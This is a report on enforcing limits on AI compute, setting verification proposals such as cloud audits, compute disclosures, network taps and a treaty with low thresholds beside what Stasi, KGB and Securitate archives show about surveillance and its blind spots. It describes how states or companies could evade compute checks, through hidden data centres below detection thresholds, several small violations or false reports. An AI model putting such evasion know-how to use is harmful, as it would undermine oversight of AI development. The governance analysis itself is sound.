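# What the archives of surveillance states show about enforcing limits on AI compute

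## What would limits on AI compute require someone to watch?

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and AI chips are the specialised processors that supply it. A compute limit caps, licenses or bans the use or possession of AI chips above some amount. Several research groups and campaigners want such limits because they think AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to keep it safe. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked for something similar in an open letter urging the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took up that appeal in *How to pace the US frontier*.

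Enforcing a limit on AI compute requires someone to find the chips, check what they are doing and, under the strictest proposals, monitor the people who know how to use them. This is usually called verification. In the twentieth century, the secret police of East Germany (the Stasi), the Soviet Union (the KGB) and communist Romania (the Securitate) tried to watch the general population, not only suspects, and historians have since been able to read many of their files. How relevant those files are to AI depends on what a compute limit would require someone to watch, which varies greatly between proposals.

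### Why compute, and not data or ideas

AI chips multiply large tables of numbers very fast. Engineers measure that work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The Nvidia H100 performs 990 trillion of these a second, and most proposals count other chips in "H100-equivalents". A data centre houses racks of such chips, along with the cables, power supply and cooling they need. Developers use the chips for training, which adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well, and for inference, which means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Most limits target training, because that is how developers make more capable systems.

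Developers also need data and algorithms, but anyone with access can copy those in seconds, whereas chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. *How to Catch a GPU*, a study by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) for the Existential Risk Observatory, lists the bottlenecks. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, which complicates this, but a regulator could plausibly count most new chips as they leave the factory.

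Counting the chips already sold is harder. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

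Large clusters are also detectable because they use so much electricity. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts continuously, and the cooling plant that removes the heat is visible in satellite images. One open-source program for spotting data centres in such images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. A site with a thousand chips can use the kind of chillers found on the roofs of hospitals and supermarkets. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection is mostly feasible at 10,000 H100-equivalents and gets much worse below that, and that a determined state might hide even a site of 10,000 to 100,000. How hard a limit is to enforce therefore depends in large part on its threshold, the amount of compute above which it applies.

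### Declared and undeclared use

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at the research organisation RAND, starts from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses for nuclear material. One party, the "Prover", declares what it does with its compute, and another, the "Verifier", tests the declaration.

For compute that the owner has declared, the verifier must establish that the models and their outputs came from the work described, and that this work obeys the rules. For undeclared compute, the verifier must check that known data centres are not doing extra work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used for violations.

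A sensible cheat targets the weakest of these checks. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of secret sites, someone who wants to break the rule will build a secret site, and inspectors will catch only 20% of cheats overall. A proposal can therefore check declared compute well and still be weak as a whole. Baker and colleagues add that a cheat might also combine several violations, each too small to notice.

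### Export licences

The lightest kind of limit already exists. The United States requires licences to export high-end AI chips to many countries, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who gets a licence. Enforcing this limit requires watching chip makers, dealers, shippers and foreign buyers, but not what researchers in California are working on. Officials look mostly at the sale itself and occasionally check afterwards where the chips went. Smugglers have got some chips past them.

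Limits require closer watching when foreign customers rent chips over the internet instead of buying them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes auditing cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. For each customer, the provider would multiply four numbers: the chip's peak speed, the fraction of that speed used, the seconds of use and the number of chips. A customer who runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days at half speed has used about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An auditor would compare the total with whatever cap applies. Customers can spread their work over several providers, so the providers would need to share information, much as American banks do to catch money launderers. The auditor would still not learn what the customer computed.

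### Verified company reports

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting and policy group, proposed that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among research, safety work and customers. Outside auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support (Lifland 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). A company that claimed to be slowing down could then prove it to its rivals.

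Dean and Larsen (2026) describe the procedure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The company logs every job on its chips. For a research job, the log holds the owner's name, chip type, time, code and datasets. For a customer's request, it holds the account, the model, the quantity of text and, unless the customer has an agreement that the company will not retain it, the conversation itself. AI and human reviewers then sort the jobs into "capabilities" work, which makes AI more powerful, and everything else. About every two weeks, the company publishes the totals, with short descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the "everything else" category, and an auditor checks them.

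In the proposal's made-up example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on customers. The aim is to reduce the research share. In a shorter version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest a 15% cap and estimate that imposing it from January 2027 would delay the start of rapid AI self-improvement by about a year.

Dean and Larsen think their basic procedure would not keep reports accurate if a company were under pressure to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, but nobody has built the system to test this. If the figure means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reports 15% could be spending 21%, a big overshoot for a cap meant to be low. They also worry about executives who lie, staff who conspire without their bosses' knowledge, and the fuzzy line between research that makes AI safer and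 research that makes it stronger. An auditor who can count chip-hours would still need judgement to decide what a project is for.

Lifland argues that nearly every other limit, short of switching the chips off, needs this kind of accounting too. Otherwise a company could obey any rule on the chips auditors can see and break it on the rest. So auditors have to know the company's whole stock of compute, including what it rents elsewhere, but they don't have to know anything about its staff's private lives.

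### An agreement on thousands of chips

Governments might also bind each other with rules. Baker and colleagues consider requirements such as testing powerful models for dangerous abilities before release, or halting development of a model that poses unmanageable risks. They cover only "large-scale" use, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Five thousand H100s running at half speed for three months would perform roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the compute used to train the biggest models of 2023. Baker and colleagues add that a practical threshold might be higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips.

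Limits on AI compute would require someone to watch the operators of large data centres, including governments, and the people who work there. A rival government or an international body would check at chosen intervals that the chips had done only what their owner declared, if possible without seeing trade secrets. Some of the evidence could come from monitoring devices attached to the chips, though at far fewer places than a general search would cover. In a 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten use, Pilz and Heim put the number of data centres of all kinds above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, which they thought was probably an undercount.

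Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude small clusters and home computers from checks, because checking them would intrude on far more people. They see this exclusion partly as protection against government overreach. But once a powerful model exists, someone might be able to do harm with it on relatively few chips, and an agreement of this kind would probably miss that.

### A treaty with a very low threshold

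The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, whose researchers believe that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a full draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, ban further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, and require monitoring of every run above 10²² FLOP. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site.

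Those numbers are very low. The treaty would forbid training runs as large as DeepSeek-R1's, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the 16-chip limit to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the ban, while a site with 10,000 of them would reach the ban in little more than a day. The speed of a large site explains why the draft calls for on-site inspectors instead of an annual report.

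Scher and colleagues set the threshold there because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, by about a factor of three each year on one historical estimate. At that rate, a run that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need about a ninth as much in two years. A high threshold would soon be useless, and a low one would have to keep falling, eventually towards the level of home computers. They say that monitoring those would be wrong, and perhaps impossible, so they propose restricting research to stop algorithms from improving.

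So the treaty would need both a new international body and the member states to keep watch. The international body would track chips from the factory onward, keep inspectors and cameras at the monitored sites, and order the power off wherever it could not tell what the chips were doing. Both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each monitored training run. Member states could demand short-notice inspections of suspicious places and would also keep spying on one another. Sixteen chips are very hard to find, though. By the proposal's own estimate, detection would become quite difficult somewhere below 100.

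Limits on AI compute would also require someone to watch people. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, explains that watching chips is not enough because about half of the algorithmic advances behind two well-known models came from experiments on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. He considers experiments that small effectively undetectable, but the experts are easier to find. His best guess is that tens of thousands of people could advance the frontier. His low estimate is in the thousands, and his high estimate, which counts every software engineer, is in the tens of millions.

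Scher lists 28 ways to check on researchers. Several are mild, such as keeping records or having a second organisation review research plans. Others are more intrusive, including monitoring software on work computers, permanent auditors in the office, interviews by the verifying body (perhaps with the researcher's own country overseeing them), sting operations, and lie detectors, though he notes that scientists have not shown these to be reliable. He offers the list as a catalogue and warns that some items may prove undesirable on closer inspection. The draft treaty asks for non-invasive methods for monitoring researchers and acknowledges that a government could misuse the power to track them. As safeguards, it proposes narrow powers, control by several countries and openness.

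### Six ways of checking, and which of them are ready

Baker and colleagues sort the available methods into six layers. They think each layer, if fully built, could verify an agreement on its own, so several together would provide redundancy.

| Layer | How it works | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps a protected record of what it runs | Some features are common today, but not yet secure enough against a hostile state |
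| Network taps | Devices on the cables copy traffic between chips, and analysts compare it with the declared work | Design stage |
| Sensors | Meters track power use, and a trusted computer re-runs samples of the declared work to see whether the totals add up | Early experiments |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff get safe channels, and perhaps rewards, for reporting violations | Ready now, effect unknown |
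| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready now, effect unknown |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | In use for other purposes, but hard for third parties to check |

Recent work shows that the technical layers still have far to go. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a network tap and excludes the search for hidden data centres from its scope. For the sensor layer, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current in an Nvidia H200 chip, including some taken while training was hidden within ordinary service to users. That is the right test to run, but testing one type of chip on a bench is a long way from monitoring a hostile data centre with 100,000 of them. FAR.AI's *AViD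 Workshop 2026* describes a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers on these methods. The agenda ranged from cryptographic proofs to analogue sensors, which suggests that the field is still deciding which methods to use.

Confirming that chips run only approved, finished models is easier than confirming that a training run stays below a threshold. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that researchers increasingly prefer the easier task and warns against relying on it alone.

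Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that low-tech inspection, such as visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, could start at once if governments allowed it, whereas most of the other methods in their survey need years of research first. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert who surveyed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that technical tools would allow the centres to reopen.

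The remaining layers depend on people. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a good model for whistleblower programmes. It gives informants 10 to 30% of the fines it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Nobody knows how well such a scheme would work against a government that hides its own project. Baker and colleagues say this would depend on how many accomplices the project needs and how loyal they are, and that the success of interviews would depend on how well those accomplices lie. The oldest methods are also the ones available soonest: employees reporting on their employers, officials questioning employees, and agencies spying on both.

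Critics of strict compute limits say that enforcing them would take a surveillance state. Proponents say that dangerous AI development needs so many chips that watching a few large sites would be enough.

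## Which surveillance states left archives, and what can the files prove?

Secret police files bear on that disagreement, because several of the states concerned collapsed so fast that outsiders got hold of the paperwork.

### How the files came open

The Stasi left the fullest record, even though its staff tried to destroy files. On 6 November 1989, three days before the Berlin Wall fell, the minister, Erich Mielke, told the most exposed local offices to destroy their internal rules and move sensitive files somewhere safer. By late November his successor had in effect allowed staff to destroy almost anything. Münkel (2015), in *Staatssicherheit*, a collection of essays by historians of the Stasi, describes how citizens stopped them. An employee admitted the destruction on the radio on the morning of 4 December. Citizens walked into Stasi offices that day, and by the next evening they had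 occupied almost all the regional headquarters.

It took another two years to settle who could read the files. One citizens' committee drew up a plan to destroy them in stages. But in a poll published in April 1990, 86% of East Germans said victims should be able to see their own files. A German law of December 1991 granted that right, let victims learn the real names behind informers' cover names, and gave researchers and journalists access. The archive holds about 111 kilometres of documents, according to *About the archives* by BStU, the German agency that ran the archive until 2021.

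Romania moved more slowly. After the revolution of December 1989, a new domestic intelligence service inherited most of the Securitate's files, along with some of its officers and informers. Parliament passed an access law only in 1999. *Inside the Securitate Archives*, by the political scientist Lavinia Stan, describes a visit in 2004, when the service still held about 60% of the archive and was offering to hand over 12 kilometres of files.

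Historians gained access to many Soviet state archives after 1991, but the KGB's central records in Moscow have stayed mostly closed. Historians have relied instead on files the KGB left in the republics that broke away, above all Lithuania. *Secret Leviathan*, by the economic historian Mark Harrison, draws on Lithuanian KGB files available at the Hoover Institution in California, according to Åslund's (2023) review. Harrison also gives an example of how wrong outsiders can be before an archive opens. The Soviet government and its main economic committee published 3,990 decrees between 1930 and 1941, and Western scholars assumed that this was a large share of the total. They later learned that the two bodies had issued 32,415, so only about 12% had been published.

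Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia keep the files of their communist-era secret police in public institutions that researchers can use. In Iraq, Kurdish rebels captured secret police papers in 1991, and the 2003 invasion exposed the records of Saddam Hussein's Ba'ath Party. The Hoover Institution held the party records for years before the United States returned them to Baghdad in 2020.

Syria is the most recent case. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024, families, reporters and investigators entered abandoned prisons and intelligence offices and found detainee records and surveillance reports, though some had been burnt or looted. These records can help establish what happened to particular prisoners, but scattered finds are a poor basis for estimating how much the police missed.

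### How big the secret police were

Gieseke's *The History of the Stasi* describes the Stasi as the world's largest secret police force relative to population by the 1980s. According to BStU, it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers at the end of that decade. Stan gives official Romanian figures for 1989.

| | Full-time staff | Residents per staff member | Informers | Residents per informer |
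|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany, about 16.5 million people | 91,015 | about 180 | 189,000 | about 87 |
| Romania, about 23 million people | 14,259 | about 1,600 | 144,289 | about 160 |

Relative to population, the Stasi had about nine times as many employees as the Securitate but less than twice as many informers. The staff totals aren't fully comparable because the Stasi's includes a regiment of guards, but that explains only a small part of the staffing gap. According to Stasi-Mediathek, an online selection of Stasi documents, about 173,000 of the Stasi's informers were in the "Abwehr", the branches that dealt mainly with East Germans.

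The informer total is less reliable than it looks because it is a count of files. After the historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk challenged it, the agency's researchers tested one category, files on the safe houses where officers met informers. BStU's *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014) found that 370 of the 872 files in the sample were unusable because they were missing, in bad shape or poorly kept by officers. Of the other 502, 245 involved no real informer. In many of these cases, Stasi officers had rented the place themselves under a cover story.

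The sample may overstate how many informers were imaginary. The Stasi had reclassified many such files in 1983 and 1984, and the researchers suspect that in late 1989 its staff destroyed more of the files with real people in them. The Stasi's own statistics listed 25,730 safe-house files as having an informer attached. Even in the worst case, removing half of them would lower the total number of informers by only about 7%.

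Dormant informers are probably the bigger problem. According to the same report, many informer files lay untouched in officers' steel cabinets for long periods, but it doesn't estimate how many. So 189,000 is best read as the Stasi's number of registered informers.

The same mistake would be worse with Romanian files. The archive contains 507,003 informer files from four decades, more than three times the number of informers active in 1989. Ivănescu (2014) notes in *A Typology of Documents and Files Created by Securitate Between 1948–1964* that officers also kept personal files on people who had refused to inform. A name on a file therefore doesn't prove that the person worked for the police.

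### What the police never noticed

A border post's arrest records alone can't show what share of the people who tried to cross were caught. Ninety arrests in a year would be 90% of those who tried if ten others got across unseen, but only 9% if 910 did.

Criminologists call the number of undiscovered cases the dark figure. Historians can't work it out from police files alone, because the officers wrote down only what they noticed. Historians also need a count made by someone else. Inspectors of AI data centres would have the same problem. If they found ten secret sites, their list wouldn't show whether there were twelve or two hundred in total.

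Historians have independent evidence of some forbidden activities. West German officials registered people who arrived from the East, so historians can compare successful escapes with arrests. In the Soviet bloc, people copied and passed on banned writings, known as samizdat, and many copies survive in private hands or Western collections. Defectors have described programmes that their governments hid. Inspectors have sometimes found what foreign intelligence agencies had missed, as in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

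The outside source can be incomplete. Suppose 200 underground titles survive independently of the police, and police files mention 120 of them. A reasonable first estimate is that the police knew of about 60% of all titles, including those that have since vanished. This estimate assumes that the surviving titles are typical. Popular titles were probably more likely both to survive and to attract police attention, which would make 60% too high.

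Each outside source has its own weakness. Arrival records leave out people who died on the way or turned back unnoticed. Defectors may tell their hosts what the hosts want to hear, and inspectors can miss things.

People who expect surveillance also keep thin records of their own. In *Aktenlage*, Henke and Engelmann's (1995) conference volume on the value of the Stasi files, Ulrich Schröter compares Stasi reports on meetings of East Germany's Protestant church leaders with what mattered to the church. The Stasi lumped several important items, such as the training of clergy, under "further internal church and theological questions". But on subjects that interested the ruling party, the Stasi's reports were usually more detailed than the church's own minutes. The church had left out details because it feared that state officials would read them.

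### Flattering reports

The officers who wrote the files were often describing their own work. Stan notes that the Romanian party leadership set the Securitate numerical targets, some of them unrealistic, and that officers' periodic reviews of their cases tended to be self-congratulatory because any serious lapse counted against them. According to Securitate records, 97% of informers joined out of "political and patriotic sentiment" and 1.5% were recruited through blackmail. Those figures are hard to believe, because the Securitate automatically put people under surveillance if they refused to inform.

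Henke and Engelmann's volume argues that the Stasi's files are not mostly fiction. Stasi rules required officers to compare informers' reports with one another and to ask how each informer knew what he claimed. Internal inspection units checked the officers, and only isolated cases of invented informers have come to light. The Stasi also had to report on discontent and economic failures that other parts of the East German state glossed over.

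This is a good argument for trusting the files on plain matters, such as who met whom and when, but a weaker one for trusting them on anything that bears on the Stasi's own performance. According to the volume, reports on one's own work almost always lean towards making it look good. Officers also had to fit their conclusions to party doctrine, which blamed dissent on the West. In October 1988 Mielke was still complaining that informers mostly reported by word of mouth and that officers often wrote up the reports later from memory.

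Anyone calculating a detection rate therefore has as much reason to doubt the arrests as the misses. In Romania, the Securitate could start monitoring someone for a joke about the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. An officer with a target to meet could fill his reports with such cases, and the number of "enemies" he caught would be little help in estimating how many real opponents he had missed.

### Missing files

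Stasi staff chose which files to destroy in 1989 and 1990. At headquarters they concentrated on informers' files and on records of mail opening and phone tapping, which were illegal even under East German law. Files in current use were in officers' rooms, where staff could easily pick out the awkward ones, so some of the worst gaps are probably in the last years before the collapse.

The heaviest loss came later, with the approval of the Round Table, the forum where opposition groups and the old parties negotiated. In February 1990 it agreed to the destruction of the Stasi's electronic data. Its security working group then let the foreign espionage branch dissolve itself, and the branch got rid of almost all its files. Prosecutors in reunified Germany still uncovered its network of agents, and in 2003 the United States returned a central index of names, but the reports themselves are mostly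 gone. The records of one of the Eastern bloc's main spy services would have been useful evidence on how well governments can check on one another, which matters for enforcing compute limits.

Romania's gaps are older and in places larger. By 1974 officials had destroyed some 230,000 files on party members, under a policy of hiding which of them had informed. Another 130,000 files disappeared between December 1989 and March 1990, according to the intelligence service that took over the archive. Some burned during the fighting in Sibiu, and others vanished from officers' desks. Ivănescu adds that the rules required the folders of informers' original notes to be destroyed five years after they reached the archive, though officials didn't always do so.

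### Memorable cases

Even a complete archive would reach most readers through a few unusual files. In 2001 the Romanian writer Stelian Tănase received a copy of his own file, about 500 pages long. The file was already a selection, and he published only part of it, alongside his diary. Stan writes that the book became a bestseller mostly because it exposed one of Tănase's friends as an informer. Much of the material in these archives is duller. One Securitate report from 1971 records another writer's movements for a day, including bus numbers, street names and the amount of coffee he bought.

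Historians and journalists naturally choose files about treacherous friends over files about coffee. Officers also filed mainly by person, which adds to this bias. Henke and Engelmann's volume estimates that files organised by subject make up only about 20% of the Stasi's holdings. A researcher can fairly easily look up what the Stasi knew about one dissident, but measuring how often it failed at a given task means sampling hundreds of files, many of which may be useless, as the safe-house test showed. The result probably makes the secret police look more capable than they were, since people they never noticed have no files to publish.

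Because of these problems, the rest of this report gives a detection rate only where someone counted the violations independently of the police. Otherwise the rate is unknown, even if the files are extensive.

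## How did the secret police find out about forbidden activity?

In 1959 a KGB lieutenant colonel, writing in the organisation's in-house journal, listed five ways to detect "harmful activities": informers, officers who followed people, background checks, opened mail and hidden devices such as microphones. Hornsby (2025), in *Watching, Listening and Learning*, examined hundreds of files from Soviet Lithuania and found that officers repeatedly called informers their main weapon in their reports.

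Most of the open KGB files come from Lithuania, which was not a typical Soviet republic. Partisans there had fought Soviet rule after the war, and the KGB kept more informers per head than the Soviet average. But its officers there followed the same rules from Moscow as officers elsewhere, so their methods were probably more typical than the number of informers they kept.

The secret police learned of some offences without having to look for them. KGB reviewers counted 283 threatening or slanderous letters to the authorities, 160 illegal displays of the old national flag and 42 slogans in public places in the early 1960s. Anyone could see a flag, so the KGB only had to find out who had put it up. Even that was difficult, and in February 1964 it had 28 unsolved investigations into serious state crimes. Secret groups and escape plans were harder to investigate because officers first had to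 learn that they existed.

### How officers recruited and ran informers

Around 1960 the Lithuanian KGB had about 1,200 staff and 5,400 informers in a republic of 2.7 million people. By 1969 it had about 10,000 informers. Harrison and Zaksauskienė (2014) estimate in *Counter-Intelligence in a Command Economy* that there were about four staff and informers per thousand residents, roughly a quarter of the East German level in 1989.

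With so few informers, the KGB put them where it expected trouble. By 1970 more than 100 of Lithuania's roughly 900 Catholic priests were informers. The port of Klaipėda had more than 130 among 20,000 workers. Kaunas Polytechnic had only 20 for 8,000 students and 1,194 staff, and several faculties of Vilnius University had none.

About half of the informers in 1960 were "agents", who signed a pledge and took a codename. The others were "trusted persons", who signed nothing. They mostly reported by word of mouth, according to the Lithuanian study *Patikimi asmenys Lietuvos SSR KGB agentūrinio tinklo šešėlyje*.

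*Contracting for Counterintelligence* (Harrison, 2019) uses 21 KGB accounts, nearly all from 1961 to 1964, to reconstruct how the KGB turned people into agents. KGB officers wrote them as examples of good practice and left out the failures, so the accounts are a good guide to what the KGB was trying to do but not to how often it succeeded.

Officers usually started with a place or group they could not observe, then looked for someone with access to it. They wanted sociable people with good memories. A bad political record could help, because the regime's opponents would trust someone who had been one of them. Two-thirds of the 21 had something awkward in their own or their family's past, in some cases armed resistance to Soviet rule.

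Next, officers investigated the candidate in secret. One journalist on a business trip shared a room with a friendly "party worker" who was really a KGB officer. Officers then talked with the candidate openly, which could take a long time. In one case, an officer held twelve conversations with a candidate before the KGB believed the candidate was sincere.

The recruit then wrote out a promise by hand to cooperate and keep quiet about it. The wording varied, but the promise did not mention pay or an end date and often described the work only vaguely. The KGB promised nothing in writing, though officers sometimes verbally offered help or protection. Both sides found out only afterwards what they had agreed to. Harrison compares this arrangement to what economists call an incomplete contract, in which the quality of the work matters most but can't be specified in advance.

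Most of the effort came after recruits signed up. Officers taught them how to approach people and how to report without giving themselves away, and some assigned spy novels as homework. In Klaipėda they recruited a music student, codenamed "Neris", to talk to foreign sailors, but the sailors only wanted to go out with her. Her handler coached her to come across as serious and interested in family life. She dropped her admirers and got to know ships' officers, one of whom asked her where the local factories were. The KGB counted that as a success, since a foreigner who asked such questions might be a spy.

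Officers also checked on their informers. Eight of the 21 accounts mention a second informer, an undercover officer or some form of eavesdropping. Officers had reason to check, since seven of the 18 recruits whose early work is on record shirked by missing meetings, delaying reports or refusing to put anything in writing. Officers usually responded with long political discussions, sometimes followed by a present or cash once the work improved.

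### Did informers volunteer?

The KGB recorded 19 of the 21 as recruited by consent and two under threat. Harrison warns that consent here means only that nobody voiced a threat. A man with a wartime secret could work out for himself what might happen if he refused. When officers had no such secret to use, they sometimes hinted at trouble with a university place or a career, according to KGB Documents' *Categories of the secret KGB collaborators, recruitment and their activities*.

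The share of informers recruited with compromising evidence also depended on whom the KGB was trying to reach. In 1968, it had recruited five of its 239 informers in Lithuanian industry and transport that way. At the end of the 1960s, it had recruited 109 of 195 informers in the Šiauliai region that way.

Harrison found that willing recruits were as likely to shirk as coerced ones, but this is very weak evidence because the sample included only two coerced recruits. By contrast, Hornsby found in a much larger set of files that blackmailed informers repeatedly proved unreliable and that official guidance preferred patriots. Officers kept using blackmail, probably because they had nothing else to offer people in some circles.

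### What happened when everyone knew

People knew that informers existed, though their names were secret. Harrison calls this an "open secret" and points to a published collection of Soviet jokes with 39 entries about informers. In one, a man admires an American car in public, then pretends he thought it was Soviet because he can't tell whether the stranger he is talking to is an informer.

Fear of informers helped the regime, because people who kept their complaints to themselves could not organise. But Harrison thinks the KGB did not intend to create this fear. Informers had to win people's confidence, and general suspicion made that slower and harder. Some targets turned informers away on suspicion alone, and some potential recruits refused to inform because they feared exposure.

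One of Harrison's cases shows how the KGB infiltrated a group that strangers could not join. In the 1950s, some Lithuanian families came home from South America with teenage children, who soon wanted to leave again and began petitioning foreign embassies. The KGB sent an informer, but the group rebuffed him. Officers then worked through two of the fathers, who were communists and feared for their sons, and eventually recruited the sons, who informed on their friends. When strangers could not get in, the police had to use people the target already trusted, which meant intruding on family and friendship.

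The writer Juozas Keliuotis, a former political prisoner, complained to a friend that there were KGB informers in his circle, not knowing that the friend was one. The friend reported the remark, and his handler looked for ways to make Keliuotis more suspicious of everyone else, so that he would stop seeing younger writers. They were still visiting him in 1967.

### Security officers and vetting at work

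The KGB watched workplaces through a department that had 26 officers in 1966. In 1968 Lithuania had 107 "secure facilities", including power and rail networks, electronics works, research institutes, ports and the state bank. The KGB stationed only eight to ten of its people inside them, usually reserve officers, who enforced secrecy rules and coordinated informers. The 239 informers did most of the watching. They were typically engineers with a degree who had been informing for five to 15 years.

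A senior officer noted in 1968 that the Lithuanian KGB had not identified any planted enemy agents since 1958. Most of the suspicious events it investigated turned out to be accidents, carelessness or private spite. The department had an incentive to report threats, since it justified its existence by pointing to some 2,000 "politically unreliable" industrial workers. Because it still reported no spies, it probably found none, though it may have missed some.

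The KGB also vetted people to keep suspect ones away from secrets. In *Secret Leviathan*, Harrison explains that nobody could take a white-collar or management job without KGB clearance, because nearly all Soviet business was secret government business. Officers looked through their files for compromising evidence, such as a record of resistance or a relative abroad.

Past records were a poor guide to who would cause trouble. Nazrullaeva and Harrison (2024), in *If You Do Not Change Your Behavior*, studied 790 people whom the Lithuanian KGB warned in the late 1950s and the 1970s. Most had no previous record, so officers who relied on files alone would have missed them. Former prisoners and deportees were a much smaller minority in the 1970s than in the late 1950s. This doesn't mean that vetting was useless, because the sample leaves out committed opponents, whom the KGB jailed instead of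 warning.

### Opened mail, microphones and letters from the public

Romania's Securitate had a branch, Service F, for letters, telegrams and parcels. *Scrisoarea, secretul, cenzura. Securitatea şi supravegherea corespondenţei în timpul regimului comunist* (Ivănescu, 2014) lists its tasks: pass on anything about spies and "counter-revolutionaries", intercept the mail of people already under watch, and report what the public thought of government decisions. Service F could also confiscate or destroy mail. Its rules exempted the mail of party leaders, ministers, the Soviet embassy and two newspapers, including the party daily *Scânteia*.

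By the 1980s that protection no longer covered people who wrote to newspapers. The archive researcher Liviu Țăranu said in Radio Romania International's *Romanians in Correspondence in the ‘80s* (2013) that letters to the press and to party bodies passed through the Securitate, which held back the most hostile ones. He found the originals in its archive. They were mostly about food, electricity and unpaid wages, and they never reached the officials who might have acted on them.

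In Lithuania, technical surveillance usually came after a tip. An informer would describe a flat or a circle of friends, and specialists then planted a microphone or opened the mail. One informer saw an incriminating diary in a suspect's home, so officers obtained a search warrant and pretended to discover it. This gave them evidence they could use in court without exposing the informer. Bugging could also waste a great deal of work, as it did when officers planted a microphone because of a story an informer had made up.

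Ordinary citizens also wrote to the secret police. Vladimir Semichastny, who ran the KGB in the 1960s, recalled a "sea of denunciations", most of which officers soon recognised as rumour or score-settling. The KGB sometimes sent informers to check the claims. In 1958 a worried citizen wrote anonymously about strange comings and goings at a nearby flat, which turned out to be a KGB safe house.

### Which method found the most?

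The share of discoveries that came from each method is unknown. Hornsby gives no breakdown, and one would be hard to make because officers combined the methods. If one informer heard a remark, another confirmed it and a microphone recorded it, the discovery could be counted under either informers or microphones.

The surviving numbers support, but don't prove, the KGB's view that informers mattered most. Nazrullaeva and Harrison identify 264 informers in data from 359 KGB reports. But Harrison and Zaksauskienė calculate that in the later 1960s only about one in four informers supplied a useful alert in a given year. The average KGB officer received a couple of alerts a year and had perhaps one investigation.

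Finding one person could take many informers. The partisan leader Antanas Kraujelis hid for two decades after the war, and early attempts to reach him failed because his friends did not trust the informers. In 1964 the KGB recruited many more, including two of his closest contacts. One informer befriended the sister of a man who had once sheltered him. When she visited her hosts' new house, she noticed that they kept her out of one corridor, which they later locked. A second informer confirmed which village he was hiding in. Officers found the entrance to a bunker there in March 1965, and Kraujelis died in the gunfight that followed.

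### Warnings before a crime

From the late 1950s the KGB increasingly called people in to warn them before they had done anything it wanted to prosecute. It called this *profilaktika*, the medical word for preventing disease. Officers summoned people who told political jokes, passed on foreign radio news, showed too much interest in state secrets or mixed with foreign sailors. In about a tenth of the cases that Nazrullaeva and Harrison studied, the warning involved the public, for instance at a meeting where colleagues joined in the criticism. Family members could face such measures too, according to *Preventive Measures for Society*.

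*You Have Been Warned* (Harrison, 2010) describes a case from 1978. Algirdas Aulas was a section head at an electronics design bureau in Vilnius with access to top-secret documents. An informer reported him for telling anti-Soviet jokes and praising life in America. The KGB assigned other informers to him, who confirmed the report and found at least one colleague with similar views. Officers then collected formal statements from his past and present colleagues, so that he could not work out who had informed on him.

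Three officers interviewed him. He denied everything until they presented the details, then admitted to the jokes and said he had only wanted to keep his staff entertained. He promised to change. The officers told the party committees at his workplace and in his neighbourhood. They recommended no further surveillance, but their superior ordered a year of it.

A warning of this kind depended on informers both before and after it was given. Officers needed private details to convince people that the KGB knew everything, and they later needed someone to report whether those people had changed. People who heard their own conversations repeated also realised that someone close to them had informed.

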